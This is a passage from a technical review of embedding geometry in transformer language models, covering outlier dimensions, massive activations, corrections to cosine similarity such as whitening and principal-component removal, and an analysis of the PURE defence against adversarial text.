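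The weights behind these outliers offer a partial test of the idea that learned normalisation parameters align a dominant direction with stored dimensions. In Pythia-12B, 16 of the 52 unusually large scales in the final normalisation belong to outlier dimensions, as do 20 of the 39 unusually large biases. The last feed-forward network's main output directions also overlap strongly with the outliers. In Llama and OPT, only the feed-forward overlap appears, and five of the eight models have no normalisation bias. Learned normalisation can therefore strengthen an outlier, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for outliers to form in these models.

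### How many dimensions and directions share the variance

In recent decoders, the most variable dimension typically holds a much smaller share of the variance than in GPT-2. Chakraborty and colleagues measured last-layer token embeddings in eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The most variable dimension held about 9% of the variance on average (range 1% to 17%), compared with the 0.1% or less that each dimension would hold in an even split. The top five together held about 19% (range 4% to 31%). Typically, one dimension leads and the next four hold less, averaging about 2.5% each.

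The researchers also checked whether these dimensions affected how the models ranked on participation ratio and effective rank. They capped values in the five most variable dimensions at three standard deviations, and the rankings stayed the same. But this cap changes only about 0.3% of the values in a normal distribution, however large its variance. The test shows that rare extreme values don't determine the rankings, but high-variance dimensions still could.

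Parupudi's measurements on sentence embeddings allow a comparison with encoders. The table converts the published participation ratios, which are fractions of the number of embedding dimensions, into approximate numbers of directions.

| Model | Type | Variance in top dimension | Effective directions | Mean cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Decoder | 41.1% | 2 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Decoder | 15.0% | 7 | 0.572 |
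| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Decoder | 14.1% | 8 | 0.753 |
| ELECTRA | Encoder | 10.1% | 17 | 0.907 |
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 8.4% | 23 | 0.954 |
| Pythia-410M | Decoder | 5.9% | 13 | 0.580 |
| Mistral-7B | Decoder | 3.2% | 16 | 0.466 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | Decoder trained for search | 2.6% | 33 | 0.406 |
| BERT | Encoder | 1.5% | 50 | 0.549 |
| Multilingual BERT | Encoder | 0.5% | 53 | 0.445 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | Decoder trained for search | 0.5% | 115 | 0.415 |
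| Eight smaller models trained for similarity or search | Encoders | 0.2–0.4% | 118–170 | 0.016–0.707 |

The participation ratio (PR), which measures the effective number of directions, also limits the top principal component's share of the variance to between 1/PR and 1/√PR. For Mistral-7B, the lower limit is about 6%, roughly twice the share of its most variable dimension, so the top component must mix several stored dimensions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the upper limit is about 43% after allowing for rounding, so no single direction holds most of the variance, unlike in GPT-2, where one does.

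These figures fit the decoder half of the original claim only loosely. Recent decoders spread their variance over several dimensions, but the shares are uneven and the number of important directions varies across models. BERT doesn't show single-dimension dominance on this measure either. This is compatible with its cosine contributions, because a dimension with a large, constant value can contribute heavily to cosine similarity but adds nothing to variance.

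In the middle layers, by contrast, the participation ratio fell to about 1 in all eight models Chakraborty and colleagues studied, meaning that nearly all the variance lay along one direction. In the early layers, variance was spread more evenly in the Qwen models but was already concentrated in the Llama and Mistral models. The researchers pooled every token position, so massive activations at the start of each text are a likely cause of the drop.

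### Whether cosine similarity still suffers

Mean cosine similarity is lower in the newer decoders Parupudi tested than in GPT-2, RoBERTa or ELECTRA, but the comparison is biased toward that result because only the three older models' embeddings are averages over tokens. Averaging shrinks the differences between tokens and keeps what they share. Suppose each token's embedding is the sum of a part common to all tokens and an independent part of equal length. Two single tokens would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, but the averages of two ten-token sentences would have one of about 0.91.

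Agreement with human judgement is a better test of whether the scores are useful. Parupudi used seven datasets covering graded similarity, paraphrases and logical inference, and evaluated each similarity measure by the rank correlation between its scores and the human labels. Parupudi then divided the models into nine whose top dimension held more than 1% of the variance and ten whose top dimension held less.

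The best alternative beat cosine by an average of only 0.001 in the ten models that were more even, but by 0.055 in the other nine, compared with cosine's average of 0.324. The gain was largest for GPT-2, at 0.148.

The most successful alternative to cosine replaces each number with its rank within its own vector and correlates the two lists of ranks. If one coordinate is 100 and the other 767 have a typical size of 1, the large coordinate supplies most of the cosine, but in the list of ranks it is only the highest of 768. Rank correlation gained 0.053 over cosine in the nine models. Canberra distance, which divides the difference in each coordinate by the combined size of the two values, gained 0.051. Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences without rescaling them, gained only 0.028, so limiting the influence of each coordinate seems to help more than avoiding squares.

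Replacing cosine with a better measure helps a raw language model but doesn't make it a good similarity model. On STS-B, a standard set of sentence pairs with similarity ratings, the best alternatives to cosine raised the average correlation for the nine models from 0.479 to 0.566. The ten models with more even dimensions, nearly all of them trained to produce comparable embeddings, averaged 0.857 with ordinary cosine.

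To test whether dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed the top principal components and scored the pairs again. These are the averages for the nine models:

| Directions removed | Correlation with cosine | Advantage of the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.324 | 0.055 |
| Top one | 0.364 | 38% smaller |
| Top five | Not given | 76% smaller |
| Top ten | 0.417 | 87% smaller |
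| Ten random | Not given | 0.049 |

The random-direction control shows that removing just any ten directions would not have worked. For GPT-2, the best alternative's advantage over cosine fell to 0.016 without the top ten components but rose to 0.21 without ten random directions. The control removes the same number of directions but far less variance, since ten random directions in a 768-dimensional model hold about 1.3% of the variance on average. In the models with more evenly spread variance, however, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014. Removing high-variance directions therefore helps only where they dominate the rest.

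Removing the first direction brought 43% of the improvement from removing ten. In these models as a group, the damage to cosine similarity comes from several directions.

### Architecture or training

E5-Mistral and SFR-Embedding-Mistral are both search models built on Mistral-7B. Both keep its attention pattern and had the same general type of further training, so neither factor explains why only SFR-Embedding-Mistral's embeddings became evenly spread. Alternatives to cosine similarity improved results with E5-Mistral, but improved them by only 0.004 with SFR-Embedding-Mistral.

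Multilingual BERT is the opposite exception, because its variance is evenly spread and cosine similarity works as well as any alternative, even though it had no similarity training. Ordinary BERT has the same attention pattern and masked-word task, but its top dimension holds three times as large a share of the variance. An obvious difference between the two models is their training languages. Bernas and colleagues suggested that balanced multilingual data weakened the effect of word frequency in EuroBERT, and something similar may have happened in multilingual BERT.

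Parupudi concludes from these two exceptions that geometry, rather than training, decides which similarity measure works best. Geometry is a reasonable guide for choosing a measure, since anyone can check it in a finished model, but it isn't a rival explanation to training, because training produces the geometry. Only one model in the data is evenly spread and still does poorly with cosine, so the data can't fully separate the effects of uneven variance from those of other weaknesses in untrained embeddings.

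Among the nine models without similarity training, variance tends to be more concentrated in the decoders. Their top dimensions hold 3% to 41% of the variance, compared with 0.5% to 10% for the encoders. Even without GPT-2, the decoders average 9.6% and the encoders 5.1%. But two encoders, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, are more concentrated than the decoders Pythia and Mistral, so concentration has to be measured for each model.

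### Evidence that crowding is not universal

Some recent decoders don't crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last tokens of different prompts at every layer except the final one. The mean cosine similarity was around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 for a Pythia model, and it changed little with depth. Comparing last tokens avoids the massive activations that often occur at first tokens. Using different prompts avoids the similarity that tends to develop between tokens in the same prompt as they exchange information.

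The high figure for Pythia seems to conflict with *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024), in which Machina and Mercer find that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. They attribute this to the final normalisation, which these models learn to use in a way that evens out the space. Both findings could be correct, since the figure of 0.8 leaves out the last layer.

The 36 outliers in Pythia-12B's last layer are harder to reconcile with isotropy. Outliers that keep the same sign across inputs raise cosine similarity, and the analysis of word scores suggests that these 36 are nearly constant. Measuring cosine contributions in the large Pythia models would show how much these outliers matter, and would be a good way to start filling the gap in the data.

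Machina and Mercer's title contradicts the claim by Godey and colleagues that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention. The disagreement is smaller than the titles imply, because Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

The crowding doesn't usually begin in the stored token vectors that a decoder looks up before adding context. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) measured the mean cosine between these vectors in six recent models. It was 0.01 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.02 for Qwen3-32B, 0.05 for gpt-oss-120B, 0.06 for Gemma-3-1B and 0.13 for Llama-3.2-1B. Only SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model, had a high value, at 0.45.

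Shravan calls gpt-oss-120B an extreme case of anisotropy because the mean of its token vectors has a length of 22, about 60 times that of Llama-3.2-1B. But that length depends on the overall scale of the embedding table. The mean cosine between gpt-oss-120B's token vectors is only 0.05, so they point in widely different directions and must be much longer than their mean, roughly 100 if their lengths are similar. By mean cosine, SmolLM2's embeddings are far more anisotropic.

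### Massive activations in current open models

Massive activations are still common in recent models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts, mostly about 4,000 tokens long, through 24 models from eight families. They recorded the largest value anywhere in each network and counted 20 models as meeting Sun and colleagues' criterion for massive activations.

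That count may be slightly high. It includes Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, whose listed values are only about 59 and 742 times the median for the same token, below the required 1,000. Other tokens in those layers might meet the criterion, but the published table doesn't show them.

The size of the largest value differs enormously between models:

| Model | Largest value |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 696,320 |
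| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 |

Neither size nor release date predicts these values well. Larger models usually have larger maxima than smaller ones in the same family, but the maximum doesn't change consistently from one generation to the next. It rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then dropped sharply in Qwen3.5, and it rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Longer training had a modest effect. In Ling-mini, the maximum grew from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

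Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks. Their maximum activations were 23 and 14 times lower than those of conventional models of similar total size from the same families. But this design doesn't guarantee small activations, because gpt-oss-20b is also a mixture-of-experts model and has one of the higher maximums.

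A maximum of 696,320 may occur at only one position, so it is little evidence of whether two ordinary tokens or sentences will have similar embeddings. Chen and colleagues distinguish their measurement from tests for dimensions that are extreme across many tokens. The measurement is mainly useful for compressing models to low-precision numbers, where one huge value can use up most of the available range.

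A single dimension can also strongly affect a recent model's performance. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) reports that masking the single most damaging dimension of Qwen3-8B cut its performance by 51.3% on average across test subjects. The researchers chose that dimension by its effect on performance, so the result doesn't show that it also dominates cosine similarity. In OPT-13B, by contrast, four extreme dimensions have almost no effect on accuracy.

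### Designs that weaken massive activations

A gate gives an attention head an alternative to a sink token when no token is useful to attend to. The gate multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. When that number is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested several versions of gated attention. According to the review *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a separate gate for each head reduced the attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, from about 1,053 to 94. When all heads shared the same gate values, activations also fell, but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. Large activations therefore aren't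 necessary for an attention sink. The review notes that the tested model, with 15 billion parameters and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, doesn't match the systems now in use.

In experiments in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), gates computed from the current embedding nearly eliminated massive activations with little effect on prediction, but gates that depended only on a token's position or identity did not. This supports the explanation that a sink lets a head switch off in some contexts, since a gate that ignores context can't do that.

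OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a simpler device, a learned score in each head that takes up some of the attention without belonging to any token. Sun and colleagues prevented massive activations in GPT-2 by adding an extra key and value, and the gpt-oss score is similar but supplies no value vector. Activations in gpt-oss-20b still reach a maximum of 43,008, so a learned sink of this kind doesn't reliably keep them small.

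Other recent models, called hybrids, replace most of their full-attention layers with linear attention. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, while linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, which takes less computation for long texts. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* that activations in these models peak immediately before each full-attention layer. In five designs with one full-attention layer in every twelve, the peak was in that position at least 99.4% of the time.

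Activations between the peaks stayed high when full-attention layers were close together. In a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model, these activations averaged 18% of the lower neighbouring peak when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. The same pattern of peaks and plateaus appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. Measured dominance in a hybrid model could therefore change sharply from one layer to the next, so measuring a single middle layer would summarise the model poorly.

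Su and colleagues also trained small hybrids with and without gates on the full-attention layers. The gates made the peaks much smaller but did not remove them. This is compatible with reports that gating eliminates massive activations, because Sun and colleagues count only values above 100 as massive, so a peak of 94, for example, would not qualify. Qwen3.5 combines gates with three linear layers for every full-attention layer, which may explain why its peaks are low, although its developers changed other things too. In six hybrids without such gates, deleting the four largest values before every full-attention layer lowered average accuracy by 22% to 64%.

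None of these studies of gated and hybrid models reports how many last-layer dimensions are large at every token, or what share of cosine similarity comes from them. 藤原 and 新納's GPT-2 kept such dimensions even though it had the extra key and value that prevent massive activations. Qwen3.5's last-layer embeddings may therefore be no easier to compare than Qwen2.5's, despite its small maxima.

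## Correcting similarity measures for dominant dimensions

The usual corrections for dominant dimensions shift, rescale or delete parts of the embeddings before computing cosine similarity. They work on a trained model without changing it. How well they work depends on whether the dominant dimension has a large mean or a large variance, and on whether the model has already learned to produce comparable embeddings.

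### Five corrections

Mean subtraction replaces each embedding v with v − μ, where μ is the average embedding over a sample of text. This removes anything that all embeddings share, including a constant coordinate of any size.

Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation σᵢ over the sample:

zᵢ = (vᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

After standardising, every dimension has the same variance, so a dimension that held 41% of the total in a 768-dimensional model now holds 0.13%. Three perfectly correlated dimensions still form a single direction, but it holds only 3/768 of the variance. Standardising can't break up a direction spread over hundreds of dimensions.

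Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed removing principal components. Their method subtracts the mean, finds the top D components u₁ to u_D, and deletes the part of each embedding that lies along them:

v′ = (v − μ) − Σ (uᵢ · (v − μ)) uᵢ

Mu and Viswanath suggest setting D, the number of directions removed, to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, which gives 7 for a 768-dimensional model. Their published formula and the version in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) both use v instead of v − μ inside the sum. Applied as written, the formula leaves the constant −uᵢ · μ along every removed direction. In the static word vectors that Mu and Viswanath studied, the mean is only a sixth to a half as long as a typical vector. But for a coordinate that averages 180, the leftover constant would be as large as that average.

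Whitening rescales every principal component to a variance of 1. If the covariance matrix of the embeddings is UΛUᵀ, with the components in U and their variances in Λ, the most common version (ZCA) is

z = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ(v − μ)

According to *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), ZCA moves the vectors less, on average, than any other kind of whitening. But all full whitenings of the same data give the same cosine similarities, because they differ only by a rotation.

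Whitening shrinks large components but also enlarges small ones. A component with a variance of 0.0001 grows a hundredfold, even if it contains only noise. Diera, Galke and Scherp (2024), in *Isotropy Matters*, therefore add a constant ε to each variance before taking the square root. With ε = 0.01, the same component grows only tenfold, while one with a variance of 1 hardly changes. Whitening also needs far more data than standardising, because in 768 dimensions it estimates 295,296 variances and covariances instead of 768 variances.

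The remaining correction, rank correlation, was the most successful alternative to cosine in Parupudi's tests. It needs no sample of text, because it compares only the order of the numbers within each vector. Timkey and van Schijndel note that rogue dimensions still tend to have the highest or lowest ranks.

### How standardising can reverse a ranking

Suppose that three dimensions vary independently. The first two average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the third averages 10 with a standard deviation of 8. Consider the embeddings

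a = (1, 1, 14), b = (1, 1, 2), c = (−1, −1, 14)

In the first two dimensions, a matches b and is the opposite of c.

| Correction | Cosine of a and b | Cosine of a and c |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Mean subtraction | −0.87 | 0.78 |
| Standardising | 0.58 | −0.78 |
| Removing the top component | 1 | −1 |

Without a correction, a looks closer to c because both have a 14 in the third dimension. Subtracting the mean changes the third coordinates to 4, −8 and 4, which still outweigh the other coordinates. Standardising changes them to 0.5, −1 and 0.5, and a then looks closer to b. Removing the top component works here because it is the third dimension.

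### The word-similarity test

Timkey and van Schijndel tested all of these corrections except whitening on four datasets in which people had rated how similar or related pairs of words are. They represented each word by the average of its embeddings from 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They measured the rank correlation between the cosine similarities and the human ratings for 4,577 word pairs, at every layer of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet.

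Standardising was the most successful correction, improving results everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Rank correlation helped in every layer of every model, though often by less. Mean subtraction brought large gains in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

Those two layers have rogue dimensions with large means and exceptionally high variance. In the earlier example for XLNet's last layer, the dimension equals 20 for 22% of tokens and about 225 for the rest. Subtracting the mean of 180 changes these values to −160 and 45, while the other 767 coordinates together have a length of only about 21. Two tokens from the larger group would have a cosine of about 0.82, and tokens from different groups about −0.90. The average cosine would fall to about 0.24, but this would be misleading because each score would mainly depend on whether the two tokens belong to the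 same group. Standardising subtracts the mean and also divides the dimension by its standard deviation of about 85, which would leave it no more influential than any other.

Removing seven principal components helped in most layers but left the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 with poor correlations. RoBERTa did better when the researchers removed only one, which suggests that some of the other six carried useful information. In GPT-2's last layer, no number of removed components made a significant difference.

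Standardising did help in GPT-2's last layer, so that layer contains information about word meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel don't explain why removing components didn't reveal it. The reason may be that the remaining components keep their original sizes. If variance falls off slowly after the first few, the next ones dominate the similarity scores, and removing more of them eventually deletes useful information too. If the researchers' code followed the published formula, the leftover constant could also have contributed.

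After correction, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. Earlier researchers had taken the weaker match in later layers as a sign that these layers specialise in the training task. For word meaning, at least, much of that drop came from how researchers compared the embeddings. The test is less informative about individual tokens, because averaging a word's embeddings over hundreds of sentences removes most of the differences between its uses.

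### Whitening helps some models and harms others

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, whitened sentence embeddings from four encoders and compared the similarities between them with human ratings on seven datasets. The average correlation rose from 0.630 to 0.678 for BERT and from 0.595 to 0.677 for RoBERTa. For LaBSE, which had been trained to give translations of a sentence similar embeddings, it rose only from 0.716 to 0.717. On one dataset, SICK, whitening lowered the correlation for all four models, although Huang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

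Diera and colleagues found a similar contrast in code search, where a model finds the code that matches a comment. They scored models by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer. With the best ε, whitening raised the score of the decoder Code Llama on Ruby code from 0.047 to 0.523. It added only 0.007 for CodeT5+, whose training had already included matching related texts.

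The encoder CodeBERT's score depended heavily on the choice of ε. On Go code, it was 0.002 both before and after full whitening, but 0.252 with a suitable ε. Whitening doesn't always harm a model trained for search. In the appendix by Diera and colleagues, full whitening improved the scores of a CodeBERT fine-tuned to match code with comments in five of the six programming languages, although they write that it lowered scores on most datasets.

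### How contrastive training changes the embeddings

LaBSE, CodeT5+ and most search models owe their more comparable embeddings to contrastive training, which pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart. For a query q, its match d⁺ and a batch of candidate texts dⱼ that includes the match, a common loss is

loss = −log( e^(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ e^(cos(q, dⱼ)/τ) )

The loss is small when the match has a much higher cosine than the other candidates. The constant τ sets how strongly a difference in cosine affects the loss.

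A large shared coordinate makes that difference hard to achieve. Suppose a constant supplies 90% of every embedding's squared length. If the query has a cosine of 0.8 with its match and 0 with a wrong candidate on the other coordinates, the full cosines are 0.98 and 0.90. At τ = 0.05, the match gets about five times the weight of the wrong candidate, compared with about nine million times without the constant. Training can therefore reduce the loss by shrinking the constant. It can also reduce the loss by shrinking a dimension that varies for reasons unrelated to the match, such as punctuation, because that variation makes some matching texts less similar at random.

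The incentive weakens once the differences are large enough, and with a smaller τ, smaller differences are enough. This may be why E5-large spreads its variance evenly but still has a mean cosine of 0.70 between random sentences.

Whitening partly duplicates the effect of contrastive training, which would explain why it adds little afterward. *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) reports that some computer-vision researchers use whitening instead of the contrastive step that pushes non-matching examples apart.

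Fine-tuning raised CodeBERT's average IsoScore from about 0.01 to 0.06, according to figures published by Diera and colleagues. In 768 dimensions, that corresponds to an increase from about 8 effective directions to 47. This increase is not minor, although they conclude that fine-tuning has only a minor effect on isotropy because the average score stayed low.

### A test on clinical documents

Mikkelsen's *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (July 2026) compared 13 configurations of 11 transformers on three sets of 100 clinical documents. Each set had 100 keyword queries and 100 natural-language queries, and each query had one correct document. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank within the top ten results, before and after whitening.

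| Model | Type | Trained for search or similarity | Mean cosine of documents | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Decoder | No | 0.974 | 0.523 | 0.683 |
| BioBERT | Encoder | No | 0.958 | 0.396 | 0.592 |
| ClinicalBERT | Encoder | No | 0.930 | 0.229 | 0.436 |
| BERT | Encoder | No | 0.926 | 0.250 | 0.449 |
| BioMistral | Decoder | No | 0.65–0.92 | 0.424 | 0.585 |
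| E5-Mistral, averaged over tokens, no instruction | Decoder | Yes | 0.751 | 0.663 | 0.729 |
| E5-Mistral, last token, with instruction | Decoder | Yes | 0.546 | 0.318 | 0.622 |
| BGE, GTE, MedCPT, Nomic | Encoders | Yes | 0.65–0.92 | 0.816–0.879 | 0.770–0.830 |
| Nomic without query and document labels | Encoder | Yes | 0.638 | 0.867 | 0.818 |
| BioLORD | Encoder | Yes | 0.300 | 0.798 | 0.777 |

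Mikkelsen divides the models into three tiers of anisotropy by mean cosine similarity (above 0.92, between 0.65 and 0.92, and below 0.65), and each tier contains both encoders and decoders. Whitening helped models without retrieval training in both families, adding about 0.20 for the encoders and 0.16 for the decoders.

Training made a much larger difference. BERT and BGE have the same architecture, but BGE scored 0.872 and BERT 0.250. Whitening closed only about a third of that gap, so the shape of BERT's embedding space explains only part of its lower score.

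The tiers don't predict which models benefit from whitening. E5-Mistral with instructions had the second-lowest mean cosine but gained the most. Mikkelsen attributes this to its geometry, which he describes as still uncalibrated despite retrieval training. But this explanation is circular, because Mikkelsen uses a model's response to whitening to decide whether it belongs in the group that whitening helps.

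The sample of documents was also small for whitening. In each round, Mikkelsen calculated the transformation from 80 documents and tested it with queries for the other 20, ranking all 100. Eighty documents can vary along at most 79 directions, while the models have 768 to 4,096 dimensions. The measured variance in every other direction is zero, so the ε of 0.00001 alone determines the scale there and enlarges those directions about 316 times. BERT's 79 measured directions grow only about 33 times on average, judging by its mean cosine. Whitening therefore gives much more weight to the part of a query outside those 79 directions, which only the 20 held-out documents can match. The correct document was always one of those 20, so whitening may have made it artificially easy to find.

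The losses for the retrieval-trained encoders are better supported because they appeared at every ε Mikkelsen tried, while the effect on several other models changed direction depending on ε. The small sample could still account for part of these losses.

The scores by layer agree with earlier evidence that decoder embeddings are highly concentrated in the middle of the network. The published decoder scores fall from between 0.38 and 0.55 at the input to about 0.04 or less a third of the way through, then recover to between 0.32 and 0.66, although Mikkelsen describes the decoders as improving with depth without a deep trough. E5-Mistral's scores collapse whether the embedding is an average over tokens or only the last token, so extreme first tokens are unlikely to fully explain the drop. BGE's score drops less, from 0.40 to 0.11, and recovers mostly in the last layers, where its variance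 also spreads over more directions.

### Deleting half the dimensions

Outlier dimensions can remain after contrastive training and have little effect on search quality. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, looked for them in six contrastively trained models. They averaged the embeddings of many search queries and counted the dimensions more than three standard deviations from the rest. The five encoders had one to five outliers each, and removing them changed search quality no more than removing random dimensions did.

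E5-Mistral, the only decoder, had 32 outlier dimensions. Removing them raised its search score from about 0.626 to 0.651, on a scale from 0 to 1. Twelve were also among the 19 dimensions that did the most damage individually. This fits Mikkelsen's result for E5-Mistral and Parupudi's finding that the model still has a fairly dominant dimension, unlike SFR-Embedding-Mistral.

Takeshita and colleagues also deleted half of all dimensions at random. Five of the models kept 95% to 100% of their search performance, and Contriever kept 87%. On classification tasks, every model kept at least 95%. E5-Mistral kept 90% of its search performance after losing 90% of its dimensions.

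They had expected models with more evenly spread embeddings to lose more performance from such cuts. To test this, they took checkpoints of BERT and T5 during contrastive training. As training progressed, the embeddings became more even and search improved, but the models kept about the same proportion of their performance when the embeddings were halved.

Their explanation is that many dimensions make results worse, so a random cut removes harmful dimensions along with helpful ones. Deleting one dimension at a time improved search for 498 of Contriever's 768 dimensions. But most of these changes were only a thousandth or two, and changes that small can go either way by chance. They also point out that more than 20% of the dimensions in another model, MPNet, were harmful in five of 13 datasets. But if every dimension had an independent 40% chance of looking harmful in each dataset, about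 22% would look harmful in exactly five. The evidence that dimensions are consistently harmful is much stronger for E5-Mistral's outliers than for the hundreds of others.

Text generation can be far more sensitive to the removal of dimensions. Takeshita and colleagues deleted half of the last-layer dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, along with the matching part of the output matrix. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from about 76% to between 1% and 5%. A likely reason is that errors build up over a long answer. A model that picks an acceptable token 95% of the time would produce 100 tokens without a mistake only 0.6% of the time.

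### When a correction discards useful information

Corrections that improve similarity scores can make embeddings worse for other purposes. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, trained simple classifiers on embeddings from eight models, with and without whitening. Whitening lowered every model's average accuracy over seven datasets, by 3 to 4 points for models with 768 dimensions, 7 for one with 1,536, and 14 to 15 for those with 4,096. It did improve both BERT and LLaMA on similarity tasks.

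Full whitening is reversible, so a linear classifier could in principle undo it by adjusting its weights. But whitening gives noisy directions the same variance as informative ones, and a classifier trained on a few thousand examples can easily fit the noise. More dimensions mean more noise to fit, which would explain the larger losses. The 4,096-dimensional models were also the LLaMA decoders, so the results can't show whether decoders are more vulnerable than encoders with the same number of dimensions.

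Unlike whitening, removing a component deletes information. In static word vectors, Mu and Viswanath found that the top components largely encode how common a word is. Deleting them improved average agreement with human similarity ratings, though not on every dataset. However, a task that depends on word frequency would lose useful information. Mu and Viswanath also warn that components computed from one dataset reflect what its texts have in common. In a collection of headlines, the top component may encode that the texts are news. Removing it would make headlines easier to tell apart from each other but harder to tell apart from tweets.

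In tests by Rudman and colleagues, the most variable dimension of a fine-tuned GPT-2 could by itself classify text almost as well as the full model. Removing the top direction inside a classifier to defend it against adversarial text could therefore delete much of the information the classifier needs.

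## Removing dominant directions as a defence against adversarial text

An adversarial text is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer, for example by swapping a few words in a film review for near-synonyms. To defend against such texts, Wang and colleagues built PURE (Purified Representation), a module that removes the strongest direction from a model's last-layer embeddings before classification. The classifier loses little accuracy on unaltered text, probably because the model is fine-tuned with the module in place and can adapt to it. PURE makes BERT much more resistant to three automated attacks. It is not clear how much of this comes from removing the direction, because the module also changes how the model combines its token embeddings and adds some randomness.

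### How PURE works

The module sits between the model's last layer and the classifier. For a text of n tokens, the last layer produces a matrix X with one row per token and one column per dimension. PURE then takes three steps:

1. It finds v₁, the direction that accounts for the largest share of the summed squared lengths of the rows. This is the top right singular vector of X.
2. It subtracts the part of every token's embedding that lies along v₁:

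   X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

3. It multiplies each token's embedding by a weight and averages the results into one embedding for the whole text.

The weighting method in the third step is called parameter-free self-attention. If c is the correlation between a token's embedding and the text's average embedding, the weight is

(1 − 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ))^α

With α = 1.5, the value used in the main experiments, a token uncorrelated with the average gets about 2.5 times the weight of one perfectly correlated with it. Tokens that differ from the rest therefore contribute more to the pooled embedding.

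These steps have no weights to learn. Wang and colleagues fine-tune the whole model as usual for four epochs, without adversarial examples. PURE calculates a new direction for each text, both in training and in use, whereas all-but-the-top removes the same directions from every embedding.

An exact singular value decomposition is slow, so PURE uses a randomised method from *Finding structure with randomness* (2009). It multiplies X by r random vectors, which gives r mixtures of the columns. Strong directions dominate these mixtures, so a decomposition restricted to the space the mixtures span can recover v₁ with less computation. The main experiments use r = 8. On a dataset of sentence pairs, PURE with the randomised method took 1.2 times as long to train as ordinary BERT, compared with 1.9 times for PURE with the exact method.

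### What the removed direction contains

PURE's equation doesn't subtract the mean first, and the released code leaves centring off by default. According to PyTorch's documentation, the function the code uses then assumes that the data are already centred, but a text's last-layer embeddings generally aren't.

Centring can make the removal erase what distinguishes the tokens instead of what they share. Suppose a text has three tokens with the embeddings (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1). Without centring, v₁ lies along the first axis, and removing it leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1). With centring, the top direction would be the second axis, and removing it would leave (10, 0) for all three tokens.

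The uncentred direction lies close to the shared mean whenever that mean is large. Let m be the mean embedding of the text, θ the angle between m and v₁, and λ the largest variance of the tokens around their mean along any line. The average squared length along v₁ is at most |m|² cos² θ + λ. It is also at least |m|², because the direction of m itself already captures that much. Therefore

sin² θ ≤ λ / |m|²

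Wang and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.794 between tokens of the same text in BERT after ordinary fine-tuning. If this is the average cosine between pairs, and the token vectors have equal lengths, θ is at most about 31 degrees. It would reach that limit only if all the variation between tokens lay along a single line.

Removing the shared mean is a problem for a classifier that averages tokens, because the three leftover vectors in the example average to (0, 0). Fine-tuning can solve this by moving information about the answer to a direction that isn't removed. The similarities reported for the trained PURE model suggest that this happens, since tokens of the same text have an average similarity of 0.592 just before the module and 0.895 after it.

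A property of the singular value decomposition shows what this means. Let aₜ be the coordinate of token t along v₁ and rₜ the part of its embedding that remains. Then

Σ aₜrₜ = 0

If every aₜ had the same sign, the remainders would cancel out, as they do in the example, and could not nearly all point the same way. So in the trained model, aₜ must be positive for some tokens and negative for others, unless a few tokens in the text have much longer embeddings than the rest, which BERT's final normalisation makes unlikely. The trained model therefore seems to lose a direction that separates its tokens and keep one that they share, which is the reverse of what the module probably does when fine-tuning begins.

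This makes it hard to describe PURE as a filter for rogue dimensions. An adversarial edit can't exploit a coordinate that has the same large value for every token, because the edit leaves that coordinate unchanged.

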